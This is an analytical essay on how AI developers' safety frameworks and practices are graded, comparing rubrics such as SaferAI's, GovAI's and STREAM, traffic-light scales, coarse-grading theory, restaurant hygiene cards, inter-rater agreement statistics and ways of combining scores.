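The seven levels don't separate thoroughness from robustness, but many of the criteria deal mainly with one or the other. The criteria on testing are mostly about thoroughness. They cover whether a developer looks for a wide enough range of dangers, how often it repeats its tests, and how hard its testers try to bring out what a model can do. Effort matters because a model that fails a task when simply asked to do it may succeed after some extra training or with better tools. The checklist includes a requirement that developers show their testers try at least as hard as a real attacker would. OpenAI scored 90% on this requirement, and five companies scored 0%.

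Grades can add to a list of practices by showing how much developers differ on each one, such as how often they test. METR lists concrete timelines for when and how often a developer must test among the common elements of safety policies. SaferAI's marks for testing frequency range from 0% for OpenAI and others to 100% for Anthropic, the only perfect mark any company received on any criterion. Anthropic had committed to repeating its tests after a fixed time and after a set increase in the computing power used for training. Naver scored 90% for testing every three months, or sooner if a model's performance increased sixfold.

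A few yes-or-no questions could have covered most of this, because the frequency of testing is easy to define and check. Grading is more useful for assessing how much effort testers put into getting more out of a model. They can combine many methods, and someone has to judge whether a particular combination comes close to what an attacker would try.

Robustness matters most in the criteria that require proof that a safeguard would work. For safeguards against misuse, the checklist's example is a developer aiming to resist 99.9% of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). To earn full marks, the developer would have to show in advance, with experiments, that its planned training would achieve this. The highest score for this kind of proof was 25%. Six companies reached it, mostly by describing how they would test their safeguards rather than by giving results.

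Companies do better at describing their safeguards than at proving that the safeguards work. Amazon scored 90% for defining its security measures, which take up nearly three pages of its framework and include the encryption standards it uses. It scored 50% for proof, the highest of the twelve companies, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of the measures. For safeguards against misuse, the highest scores are 50% for definition and 25% for proof. The median score for safeguards against loss of control is 6%.

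The same grade can cover very different promises, even on a question of robustness. Four companies scored 50% for their policies on pausing development when they cannot make a model safe enough. OpenAI's framework commits it to "halt further development" once a model reaches a critical level of capability, but doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use. xAI's framework says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI's promise is narrower but much firmer. A deployer building a product on one of these models might care a lot about the difference, but would have to read the written reasons for the scores to find it.

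The weights can also give an important safeguard almost no effect on the total score. Alder's contractor might hesitate to give bad news to a client it hoped to keep. SaferAI addresses this problem with a criterion on whether the developer commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently. All twelve companies scored 0% on it. A perfect mark would have added less than 0.2 points to a company's total, compared with 1.25 points for a perfect mark on the frequency of testing, even though frequent testing isn't worth much if the developer can rewrite the results.

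### Grading whether a framework would work

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes the opposite approach to SaferAI. This GovAI rubric has only seven criteria, and for most of them graders make an overall judgement about what would happen, rather than check whether a document contains a particular item.

Two of the criteria concern effectiveness. Credibility is how likely the framework is to keep risks at an acceptable level if the company follows it, and robustness is whether the framework accounts for uncertainties. Three more concern adherence. Feasibility is how difficult the commitments are to meet, compliance is how likely the company is to comply with them, and empowerment is whether the people who carry them out have the power to do so. The last two criteria are transparency, which is whether outsiders can understand the commitments,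 and external scrutiny, which is whether third parties examine the framework.

The GovAI rubric defines robustness more narrowly than we did for Alder and Birch, because it covers pressure mainly under compliance and empowerment. For example, a safety team with no power to delay a release would get a poor grade for empowerment.

The rubric divides the seven criteria into 21 indicators. One indicator for credibility is whether clear causal pathways connect the parts of the framework to the result. For a framework that relies on testing, a scorer would look for an explanation of why the tests would detect a dangerous ability, the thresholds would trigger a response in time, and the response would keep the risk acceptable. If any of these steps depended on an unreasonable assumption, the grade should be lower, however well the framework described the other steps.

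The rubric has six grades, from A to F, including an E. A framework gets an A if it leaves only marginal room for improvement. It gets a C if it satisfies the "core aspects" of a criterion but leaves notable room for improvement, and a D if it satisfies the criterion only partially and needs major improvement. Each grade also describes whether the company's effort is in proportion to the stakes. At C, the effort is "just short of commensurate".

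An anchor's descriptions of content and effort can point to different grades. A developer might produce a framework that is close to complete on transparency with little effort, by copying a good template. The framework would deserve a B for its contents but perhaps a D for effort, and the rubric has no rule for deciding between them. Effort is also hard to judge from a finished document.

Alaga and colleagues deliberately avoid tying credibility to best practice. A company could adopt every practice experts currently recommend and still get a poor grade if those practices are not enough to keep risks acceptable. They suggest that an ideal framework might be closer to a promise not to train any frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. This approach lets a grader conclude that the whole industry is falling short, which is difficult with a rubric based on the industry's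 own standards. But the grade then depends on how dangerous the grader thinks AI is. Two graders could agree about everything in a framework and still disagree about whether it would keep risks acceptable, particularly as there is no common standard for what is acceptable.

They present a sample grid of grades for five unnamed frameworks but don't assess any real companies. They also acknowledge that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to distinguish the six tiers, and that a company may not be able to tell from a poor grade what to fix. SaferAI does much better on this last point, since each of its 780 marks comes with a suggestion for improvement.

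Stelling and colleagues expect that a framework with high marks on their 65 criteria would also score well on broader rubrics like this one. That seems likely for transparency, because both rubrics reward clear and detailed commitments, but less likely for credibility. In one of their examples, a company defines its capability thresholds precisely but sets them so high that it would release a dangerous model before crossing them. SaferAI's scorers would give the company a good mark for defining its thresholds, but a GovAI grader who noticed the problem should give it close to an F for credibility.

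What a grader notices depends partly on what they can see. Alaga and colleagues propose three ways to apply the rubric. Outside researchers could fill in a survey, or they could take part in a Delphi study, in which they grade separately, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades. The third option is an audit, in which the grader also gets access to confidential information and key staff. An auditor could ask members of the safety team whether anyone has ever overruled them, which researchers with only the published framework could not find out.

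### Grading a document and grading a practice

SaferAI's scorers read only the published frameworks. Readers can easily forget this, partly because the anchors describe practices. The anchor for 100% includes the sentence "Implementation is exemplary." Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a report on an earlier set of SaferAI's ratings, says that 100% means a company has implemented its measures in an exemplary way. This is a fair reading of the anchor, but the evidence behind the scores doesn't show how well a company has implemented its measures.

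The security scores show how much a company could raise its score through writing alone. Amazon scored 74% for its security measures, based on its combined marks for definition and proof. xAI scored 0%, because its framework says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon's security may well be better, but xAI could close a lot of the gap by publishing three pages about the measures it already has. A scorer would have trouble telling from such pages whether a company's measures work well.

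New laws may have a similar effect on scores for risk tolerance. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index quotes a newer Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident as examples of large-scale harm. State laws in California, New York and Illinois use essentially the same figures to define catastrophic risk. Anthropic scored 25% for the risk tolerance in its older policy, and would probably score higher if SaferAI graded the new wording. Its score could rise even if it accepts the same amount of risk as before. The new wording is still useful because it gives outsiders a figure to compare with the company's decisions.

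The Institute tries to separate documents from practices by grading them under different headings. One of its six categories covers safety frameworks, and uses SaferAI's four sections and some of the evidence SaferAI collected. The panel assigns its own grades and decides how much weight to give each section. Another category, risk assessment, covers "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

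| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

No company's two grades are more than one step apart. This may be some evidence that companies don't often write good frameworks and then ignore them, but both grades are based largely on what companies publish and how they answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies that write detailed frameworks probably also write detailed accounts of their testing, which could raise both grades even if their testing is no better than other companies'.

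The panel's comments suggest that companies' practices match their documents less closely than the grades imply. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute stressed the persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices. In the 2026 index, OpenAI shares the top grade for risk assessment, and two reviewers praised it for covering the broadest range of risks. But OpenAI reported that outsiders finished testing a model only after "some period of broad internal use". Even thorough outside testing before public release can therefore come too late to protect against risks inside the company.

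Whistleblowing is one of the few areas where reviewers can compare a written policy with independent evidence of what the company did. The Institute has separate indicators for how public a company's policy is, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated employees who raised concerns. Grading only the policies would have missed the discrepancies that reviewers found. The Institute concluded that Meta's policy was of reasonable quality, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what someone may say about the company. Reviewers also thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud were inconsistent with their policies.

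Most of the other practices in these rubrics leave less public evidence than whistleblowing does. A dismissed employee can sue or talk to a journalist, but outsiders are unlikely to hear that a risk committee has stopped meeting. Even for whistleblowing, evidence usually appears only after something has gone wrong. The panel disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had no reported cases of retaliation. Some reviewers thought there was too little to evaluate, while others said the clean record was at least worth noting. All three companies got an F for governance and accountability.

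## What do traffic-light scales show, and what do they hide?

A traffic-light scale is a graded scale with three levels, shown as red, amber and green. Its main advantage is that a customer can glance at a page of colours and see where a developer is weak, which would take much longer with SaferAI's 65 percentages per company. Three levels also need fewer anchors than seven. But amber often covers several situations, and a reader can't tell which one applies.

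### Two cut-offs and two extra rules

A traffic-light scale needs two cut-offs, one between red and amber and one between amber and green. For outside testing before release, a rubric might give red for fewer than 5 business days, amber for 5 to 19, and green for 20 or more. Alder's three days would get red, and Birch's six weeks would get green. A developer that allowed 5 days would get amber, as would one that allowed 19.

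Converting SaferAI's percentages into traffic-light colours can hide differences between companies. One criterion is whether a developer has published risk models, which are accounts of how its AI could lead to harm, for every type of risk it has identified. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta and xAI 50% on this criterion, four companies including Anthropic 25%, five companies 10%, and Microsoft 0%. If amber ran from 25% to 74%, six companies would be amber, six would be red and none would be green. The colours would not distinguish Meta from Anthropic, or Microsoft from the five companies that had at least mentioned the subject.

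Whoever sets the cut-offs decides what the colours mean. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) proposes red, amber and green ratings for continuously checking AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Checks on individual components produce an overall score, which the organisation compares with its own appetite for risk. Green means a claim about the system meets the required level of confidence. Amber means the claim falls short but stays within acceptable limits, so the system may need monitoring. Red means it is outside those limits and someone has to act. This suits managers deciding whether to keep a system running, but it would not suit a reviewer comparing developers, because a cautious company could show red for the same score that a more relaxed one shows as amber.

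A traffic-light scale also needs rules for practices that don't apply and for practices on which the scorer finds nothing. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents under 45 headings each, and they used three separate codes for these cases. "Not applicable" means the heading is irrelevant to the agent, "None" means they confirmed that something is absent, and "None found" means only that they found no public information.

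No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 on safety (56%). Scoring missing information as red would turn more than half of the safety entries red without evidence that the developers did nothing. Leaving those entries out of the score would be worse, since a developer could then improve its score by publishing less. Asking the companies settled few cases, because only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments in the four weeks they had to correct their entries.

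Ranking Digital Rights' *Consultation Call Generative AI Accountability Indicators V2* (2023), a set of draft criteria for companies that offer generative AI, gives full credit, partial credit or "No Disclosure Found". The lowest level's name is more accurate than "fails" because it describes what the scorer found, not what the company did. But the draft then averages the scores, so non-disclosure presumably counts as zero. It also has no separate level for a company that admits it doesn't follow a practice.

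### What amber can mean

Suppose a reviewer uses a rubric that gives amber to any developer that "partly meets" the practice of outside testing. Alder gave one contractor three days for testing. This time, suppose Birch ran its six weeks of tests with three teams but published only one sentence about them. A third developer, Cedar, has had no outside testing but promises in its safety framework to start with the next model. The reviewer could reasonably give all three amber.

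Two separate codes, one for the state of the practice and one for the evidence, would distinguish them:

| Developer | Single colour | State of the practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Amber | Partly done | Developer's statement |
| Birch | Amber | Done, according to Birch | Developer's statement, no details |
| Cedar | Amber | Planned | Published commitment |

The difference matters to a deployer, who might want to run more tests on Alder's model, ask Birch for its testers' reports, and treat Cedar's current model as untested. The reviewer could still colour the second code for quick reading. British food labels similarly give fat, saturated fat, sugars and salt a colour each, so a sugary cereal with little salt doesn't get a single amber rating.

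Separate codes take more work, and they can't make up for missing evidence. If Birch had published nothing, the entry for the state of its practice would have to be "unknown". But separate codes do let a reader see that Birch could move to green just by publishing a report, while Alder would have to do more testing.

### The 2023 review and its "maybe"

Scorers sometimes use the middle level to record their own doubt, as they did in one of the first public scorings of AI companies' safety policies. Before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to outline their policies in nine areas. It published seven companies' replies on 27 October, the same day as its own guidance. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six of the seven, leaving out Inflection.

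A group of 15 researchers, some from Cambridge and Oxford, compared each company's policies with 42 practices from the guidance. They gave 2 points for "Meets best practice", 1 for "Maybe meets best practice" and 0 for "Fails to meet best practice", so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked every score. They then converted percentage scores into letter grades from A to F.

| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade | Practices it could have clearly met, out of 42 |
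|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | 27 to 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | 21 to 31 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | 21 to 31 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | 20 to 31 |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | 7 to 24 |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | 1 to 20 |

The last column follows from the arithmetic. Anthropic could have earned its 69 points from 34 clearly met practices and one "maybe", or from 27 clearly met practices and 15 "maybes". Meta's range is much wider. It clearly met at least one practice, since the reviewers report that every company met the one on conducting safety research, but most of its other 38 points could have come from "maybes". The review's main finding, that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices, is therefore an upper limit. The reviewers published their spreadsheet, so readers could look up the individual scores and change them.

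A score of 1 on this scale means "maybe meets", which differs from "partly meets". More evidence won't change the score of a company that plainly does half of what a practice requires, but if the company's description is too vague for the scorer to decide, more detail could raise the score to 2 or lower it to 0. Giving a 1 is a sensible way to record that uncertainty. Counting it as half a practice in a total, however, assumes that about half of the doubtful companies would turn out to comply, which the reviewers had no evidence for.

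Their comments also show that companies scored low for different reasons, which separate codes would have recorded. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost points on responsible scaling because they were still preparing their safety frameworks. Microsoft lost points because it referred to OpenAI's unfinished framework. Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls, where it seems to have thought the government was asking about users' data, not training data in general. Amazon didn't mention model cards.

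The practice that every company met, "Conduct research to advance AI safety", was also a problem, because a green that everyone gets doesn't help a reader compare companies. The reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too broadly. It is also debatable how much blame companies deserved for low scores. The reviewers described the 42 practices as policies that companies should be following, while the government described its guidance as a "potential list" and an early contribution to the discussion.

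### How STREAM defines a half-point

A middle level is much easier to interpret when its anchor lists exactly what a developer has to provide. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard of this kind for one narrow subject, how developers report benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A model report earns 1 point for each of the 28 criteria it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for the rest.

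Each criterion has a "minimum" list and a "full credit" list. A report gets half a point if it includes everything on the minimum list, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the full-credit list. One criterion is how long the developer's safety team had to consider the test results before release. The minimum is some statement about the time available, and full credit requires a rough figure, such as a number of days. Another criterion requires an example question with a sample answer. For full credit, the report must also explain whether the example is typical of the test.

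Items on the full-credit list don't count towards the half-point. Suppose a report compares a model with human experts and includes how much the developer paid them and how long they took, but not whether they could use the internet. The report would get no credit, because payment and time are on the full-credit list, while access to resources is on the minimum list. This seems harsh, but it is predictable, and a developer can see exactly what to add.

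STREAM's rules for missing evidence are equally specific. Only information in the model report counts, even if a benchmark's original paper contains the rest. A developer may withhold sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party vouches for them in the report. This avoids penalising developers for keeping dangerous information private, while still requiring more than their word. The rule on applicability is weaker, because some details are necessary only "when applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders often won't be able to tell when they apply.

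In their view, a report that falls short on any of the 28 criteria doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests. They kept the middle level, worth half a point, to recognise incomplete efforts made in good faith, because a report with some useful details is better than one with none. A reader who sees only the total would miss this. A report could score 14 out of 28 by meeting only the minimum on every criterion, or by fully meeting half of the criteria and ignoring the others.

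STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could earn full marks for an excellent description of a poor test. A green score means that outsiders have enough information to judge the test themselves.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write it. They used three shades of blue instead of traffic-light colours, with white for criteria that didn't apply. Blue is probably the better choice, since a red square might suggest that the model is dangerous when the report only lacks a detail.

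Of 23 criteria, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report for at least one test. Another eight earned partial credit at best, and the remaining seven earned none. OpenAI's report earned at least partial credit on 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, and on 8 of 22 for another. The highest count for any single test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's. These counts treat partial and full credit alike, which turns the three-level scale back into a yes-or-no one. If partial credit is worth half a point, OpenAI's 11 out of 20 could represent a score from 5.5 to 11 points.

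A grid of shades also gives every gap the same visual weight. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one of the six tests, the experts had taken a harder version, so the comparison favors the model. A reader worried about biological weapons would still want this comparison far more than most of the other missing details, but the grid shows its absence only as a few pale squares.

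### Why fewer levels can attract more companies

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that a simpler scale with fewer levels can sometimes leave the public better informed, even though it gives less detail about each firm, because more firms are willing to be graded.

In their economic model, each firm knows its own quality and decides whether to apply for a certificate, which takes time and effort. The certifier measures quality perfectly but can choose how much to publish. The public assumes that a firm without a certificate has the average quality of all firms without one. A firm therefore applies only if a certificate would raise the public's estimate of its quality enough to justify the effort of applying.

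Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and applying costs 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a firm of quality *x* is undecided when

*x* − 0.4 = *x*/2

The left side is what the firm gains from an exact score after paying the cost. The right side is the average quality of the firms below it, which the public would assume is the firm's quality if it stayed out. The solution is *x* = 0.8, so only the top 20% of firms apply. A firm of quality 0.6 would get 0.2 after paying the cost, compared with 0.4 if it stayed out.

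Now suppose the certifier publishes only a pass for every firm with quality above 0.5. Firms that pass have an average quality of 0.75, and the rest average 0.25. A pass is therefore worth 0.5, more than the cost of 0.4, so every firm that can pass applies. The firm of quality 0.6 now applies because the public can't distinguish it from better ones.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honors" scheme, which gives middling firms a plain pass and publishes exact scores for the best. The table compares the schemes by the share of firms that apply and by the average squared gap between a firm's real quality and the public's estimate of it (the mean squared error). The last row extends the example to a traffic-light scale.

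| Scheme | What the public sees | Firms that apply | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The exact score | 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass-fail | A pass above 0.5 | 50% | 0.021 |
| Honors | A pass from 0.4 to 0.8, exact scores above | 60% | 0.011 |
| Traffic light | Amber from 0.4 to 0.8, green above, red for the rest | 60% | 0.011 |

The traffic light does almost as well as the honors scheme, because it hides only the differences among the top fifth of firms. But the advantage of rough grades depends on the cost of applying. If that cost is only 0.1, exact scoring attracts 80% of firms and its error falls to 0.0007, while the error for pass-fail stays at 0.021.

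The argument also works only when firms can refuse to take part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen checked this against data on environmental labels. Of 174 voluntary labels, only 5 gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine-grained or exact grades. Their theory predicts this contrast, though five mandatory labels is a small sample.

Most scores of AI companies don't require the companies' permission. Cohere couldn't have avoided its 8% from SaferAI by declining to apply, so this theory gives SaferAI no reason to use fewer levels. The theory is more relevant to scorers who want private information. Only five of nine companies completed the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for 2026, and a promise to publish only rough grades might have persuaded some of the others. But a company that refuses still gets a grade based on public evidence, so it has less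 to gain from staying out than the firms in the model do.

The theory would fit a voluntary certificate for outside audits better, because an audit takes up a lot of staff time and exposes confidential information. A middling developer might agree to an audit if the auditor would publish only an amber rating, but refuse if the auditor planned to publish "43 out of 100".

### Whether rough grades make anyone try harder

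Harbaugh and Rasmusen treat a firm's quality as fixed, but reviewers usually hope that their grades will change it. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) conclude in *Grading exams* that students who care mainly about their class rank often work hardest when the teacher publishes broad grades instead of exact scores.

For example, suppose a strong student scores 80 without studying and 95 with studying, while a weaker one never gets above 70. If the teacher publishes exact scores, the strong student comes first either way and has no reason to study. If everyone from 50 to 89 gets a B, the strong student has to study to get an A and avoid sharing a grade with the weaker one.

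An earlier version, also called *Grading Exams*, adds that when abilities differ widely, the best scheme gives fewer As than there are top students. When everyone knows everyone else's ability, fixed cut-offs also work better than grading on a curve, where a set share of the class gets an A.

For AI developers, this suggests that green should be hard to reach and that its cut-off shouldn't depend on how competitors do. If the leading developers already exceed the standard for green, they can do less and still be rated green. But the argument assumes that developers care mostly about rank, while real companies also care about costs and release dates. A demanding green also doesn't help everyone. In the example, the weaker student can't get an A and has no more reason to study than before. A developer far behind the leaders may need an amber rating that it can reach.

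### What happened when restaurants posted their grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced cards showing rough hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had already been grading the restaurants, so the main change was that customers could see the result. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene, and fewer people were hospitalized with foodborne illnesses. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants didn't fully explain the drop in hospitalizations.

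According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when grading began to 83% by 2003, and Jin and Leslie found that, after restaurants posted their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C.

The effect on health is less certain. *Impact of restaurant hygiene grade cards on foodborne-disease hospitalizations* compared the county with the rest of California from 1993 to 2000 and found 13.1% fewer hospitalisations for foodborne disease in the year after grading began. Researchers have since disputed the effect. A comparison like this can't easily rule out other local causes, such as an outbreak ending around the same time.

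The restaurant results still give some reason to think that a simple, visible grade can change what businesses do. But once 83% of restaurants have an A, the card mostly identifies the worst sixth and no longer separates good kitchens from excellent ones. A county could raise the standard for an A, but people would then have trouble comparing new grades with old ones, as they did with the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025.

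Safety grades for AI developers may not produce the same results, for two reasons. Diners see a restaurant's card at the door, when they can still eat somewhere else, but deployers usually have to look for a developer's grade. Deployers may also have only a few suitable models to choose from. A label on the page where they select a model would be more like the card in a restaurant's window.

The other difference is that hygiene inspectors visit the kitchen, while most scorers of AI companies read what the companies have written. If Los Angeles had graded restaurants on their written hygiene policies, the kitchens might not have become any cleaner.

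## Do scorers agree, and what does a total score mean?

The grade a developer gets depends partly on who reads its documents. One scorer may read a vague sentence in a safety framework as a commitment while another reads it as an aspiration, and a total score combines dozens of these judgments. In the White House study, two scorers independently marked every company on every indicator before comparing their answers. They agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues describe as "substantial agreement".

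The team attributes many of the 117 disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments and to some companies publishing much more detail than others. The whole team discussed each disputed mark and agreed on a final one.

### How much agreement is luck?

Two scorers who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the scorers achieved:

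kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the scorers agreed no more often than they would by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of two raters who agree on 90 of 100 items. Each passes 90 items and fails 10, so chance alone would make them agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and their kappa is only 0.44.

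We can estimate kappa for the White House study from its final marks, 53% of which were a yes. If each scorer also said yes 53% of the time, they would agree by chance on about 50% of the marks (0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47), and kappa would be

(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

This is an approximation, because the 53% comes from the marks after discussion, and either scorer may have been more generous or stricter at first. On a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". The agreement in the White House study was therefore probably moderate on this scale.

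The 117 disagreements amount to about 7 of the 30 indicators for each company. If chance determined which scorer gave the higher score each time, their totals for the same company would typically differ by two or three points. The top four companies finished with 25, 24, 23 and 22 points, so another pair of scorers might well have ranked them in a different order. Apple finished last with 4 points, and its position is much less likely to change.

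Disagreements between scorers affect a ranking less when one scorer is consistently stricter than the other. The stricter scorer gives every company fewer points, so the order stays roughly the same, but the overall level of the scores falls. A stricter pair of scorers might have found that companies kept 45% of their commitments instead of 53%.

Two new scorers using the finished rubric would probably agree more often than the original scorers did, because Wang and colleagues refined the criteria for each indicator as disagreements came up.

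Kappa can also be undefined when scorers agree perfectly. All sixteen companies in the study earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities. If both scorers gave every company a yes from the start, kappa is undefined for that indicator because chance would also have produced 100% agreement.

### Near misses on a graded scale

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a traffic-light scale, two scorers who choose amber and green count as just as far apart as two who choose red and green. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

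weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Larger disagreements between scorers count more. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* describes the two usual sets of weights. On a three-level scale, a one-level disagreement counts half as much as a two-level disagreement with linear weights, and a quarter as much with quadratic weights.

For example, suppose two scorers grade the same 90 practices, each giving 30 reds, 30 ambers and 30 greens, and they agree on 70. The 20 disagreements could all be between red and green, or they could be split equally between red–amber and amber–green.

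| Measure | All 20 differ by one level | All 20 are red against green |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 78% | 78% |
| Plain kappa | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Weighted kappa is useful when a bigger mistake does more harm, which is often true of grades for safety practices. But if a deployer will only use models rated green, a disagreement between amber and green matters as much as one between red and green. It would then make more sense to convert the grades to "green" and "not green" and calculate plain kappa.

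Researchers can also make agreement between raters look better by choosing the weights after seeing the results. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven mechanisms for governing AI systems on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one level on the other two. Plain kappa for these ratings is 0.53, linear weighted kappa is 0.63 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.74, so the same level of agreement could be called "moderate" or "substantial" depending on the weights. The raters had committed to quadratic weights in advance, which is good practice, and the paper gives all three figures.

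*Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends publishing both weighted versions of kappa when some disagreements matter more than others. *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* warns against using the same verbal labels for every version, because some weights produce higher values than others.

Seven ratings are also too few for a reliable kappa. If the raters had agreed on one more mechanism, the quadratic-weighted kappa would have risen from 0.74 to 0.87. For a sample this small, it is probably more informative to report that the raters agreed on five of the seven mechanisms and never differed by more than one level.

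### How well do graders of AI agree?

The graded ratings in *Beyond Training* have a plain kappa of 0.53, close to the estimated 0.51 for the yes-or-no marks in the White House study. Seven ratings on a different subject are too few to show that graded scales are as reliable as yes-or-no questions, but they provide no evidence that yes-or-no questions are better.

One way to reduce disagreement is to tie each grade to a specific piece of evidence. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) propose such a rubric in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. An assessor looks at a specified item from an AI project, such as a build log or a list of its software dependencies, and scores a security measure from 0 to 3. They describe the scores as "fully determined" by the evidence, but an assessor still has to decide which level the evidence fits, so the score also depends on how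 the levels are worded.

Well-written anchors probably help a lot. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI models graded test items about clinical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two models using a written rubric reached a kappa of 0.66, while two models without one reached only 0.18. The pairs consisted of different models, so the rubric may not explain the whole gap. Much of the disagreement without a rubric was in one direction. Of 52 items that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

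The main graded scorings of AI companies offer less evidence about agreement. At SaferAI, two researchers reviewed their colleagues' marks, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues report no agreement figure, and their process wasn't suited to producing one because reviewers could see the first scorer's mark before forming their own view. They publish the quotation and reasoning behind every mark, so outsiders could rescore the frameworks and compare.

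SaferAI also had different people score different sections. If the researcher who first scored governance was more generous than the one who scored the other three sections, governance would look stronger across the industry. The two reviewers checked that marks were consistent between companies, which doesn't necessarily show whether one section was scored more generously than another.

Scorers can't calculate agreement unless they keep each person's marks. Panel members for *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) independently rated AI platforms from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, but nobody kept the individual ratings. The paper lists this as something to fix. It also recommends checking for a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a company influences every mark. One sign is that ratings on quite different subjects rise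 and fall together.

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose a better procedure for their five-level rubric. Two evaluators score separately and calculate weighted kappa, with weights declared in advance, before they discuss anything. They can then agree on final scores, but they keep their original scores to identify which anchors need rewriting. Prabhakar and colleagues advise against interpreting small differences between totals until the level of agreement is known.

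### Four totals from the same marks

Even if scorers agreed on every mark, someone would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose a rubric scores two developers, Elm and Fir, from 0 to 100 on each of five practices. Elm does all five moderately well, while Fir does three very well and neglects the other two.

| Practice | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 50 | 90 |
| Internal red-teaming | 50 | 90 |
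| Safeguards against misuse | 50 | 90 |
| Security of model weights | 50 | 0 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 50 | 0 |

Four reasonable rules for combining these marks give Elm and Fir two wins each.

| Rule | Elm | Fir | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count practices with any evidence | 5 | 3 | Elm |
| Count practices that score at least 75 | 0 | 3 | Fir |
| Take the mean | 50 | 54 | Fir |
| Take the weakest practice | 50 | 0 | Elm |

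A yes-or-no rubric counts the practices that meet a bar, so the result depends on how high the bar is set. Elm wins 5 to 3 with any bar up to 50, while Fir wins 3 to 0 with any bar above 50 and up to 90. Two yes-or-no rubrics covering the same practices could therefore rank the developers in opposite orders.

The mean lets strength in one practice make up for weakness in another. This is reasonable for practices that can partly replace each other, such as internal and outside testing. It is less reasonable for the security of Fir's model weights. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards that earned Fir a 90, and outside testing of the original model won't help much after that.

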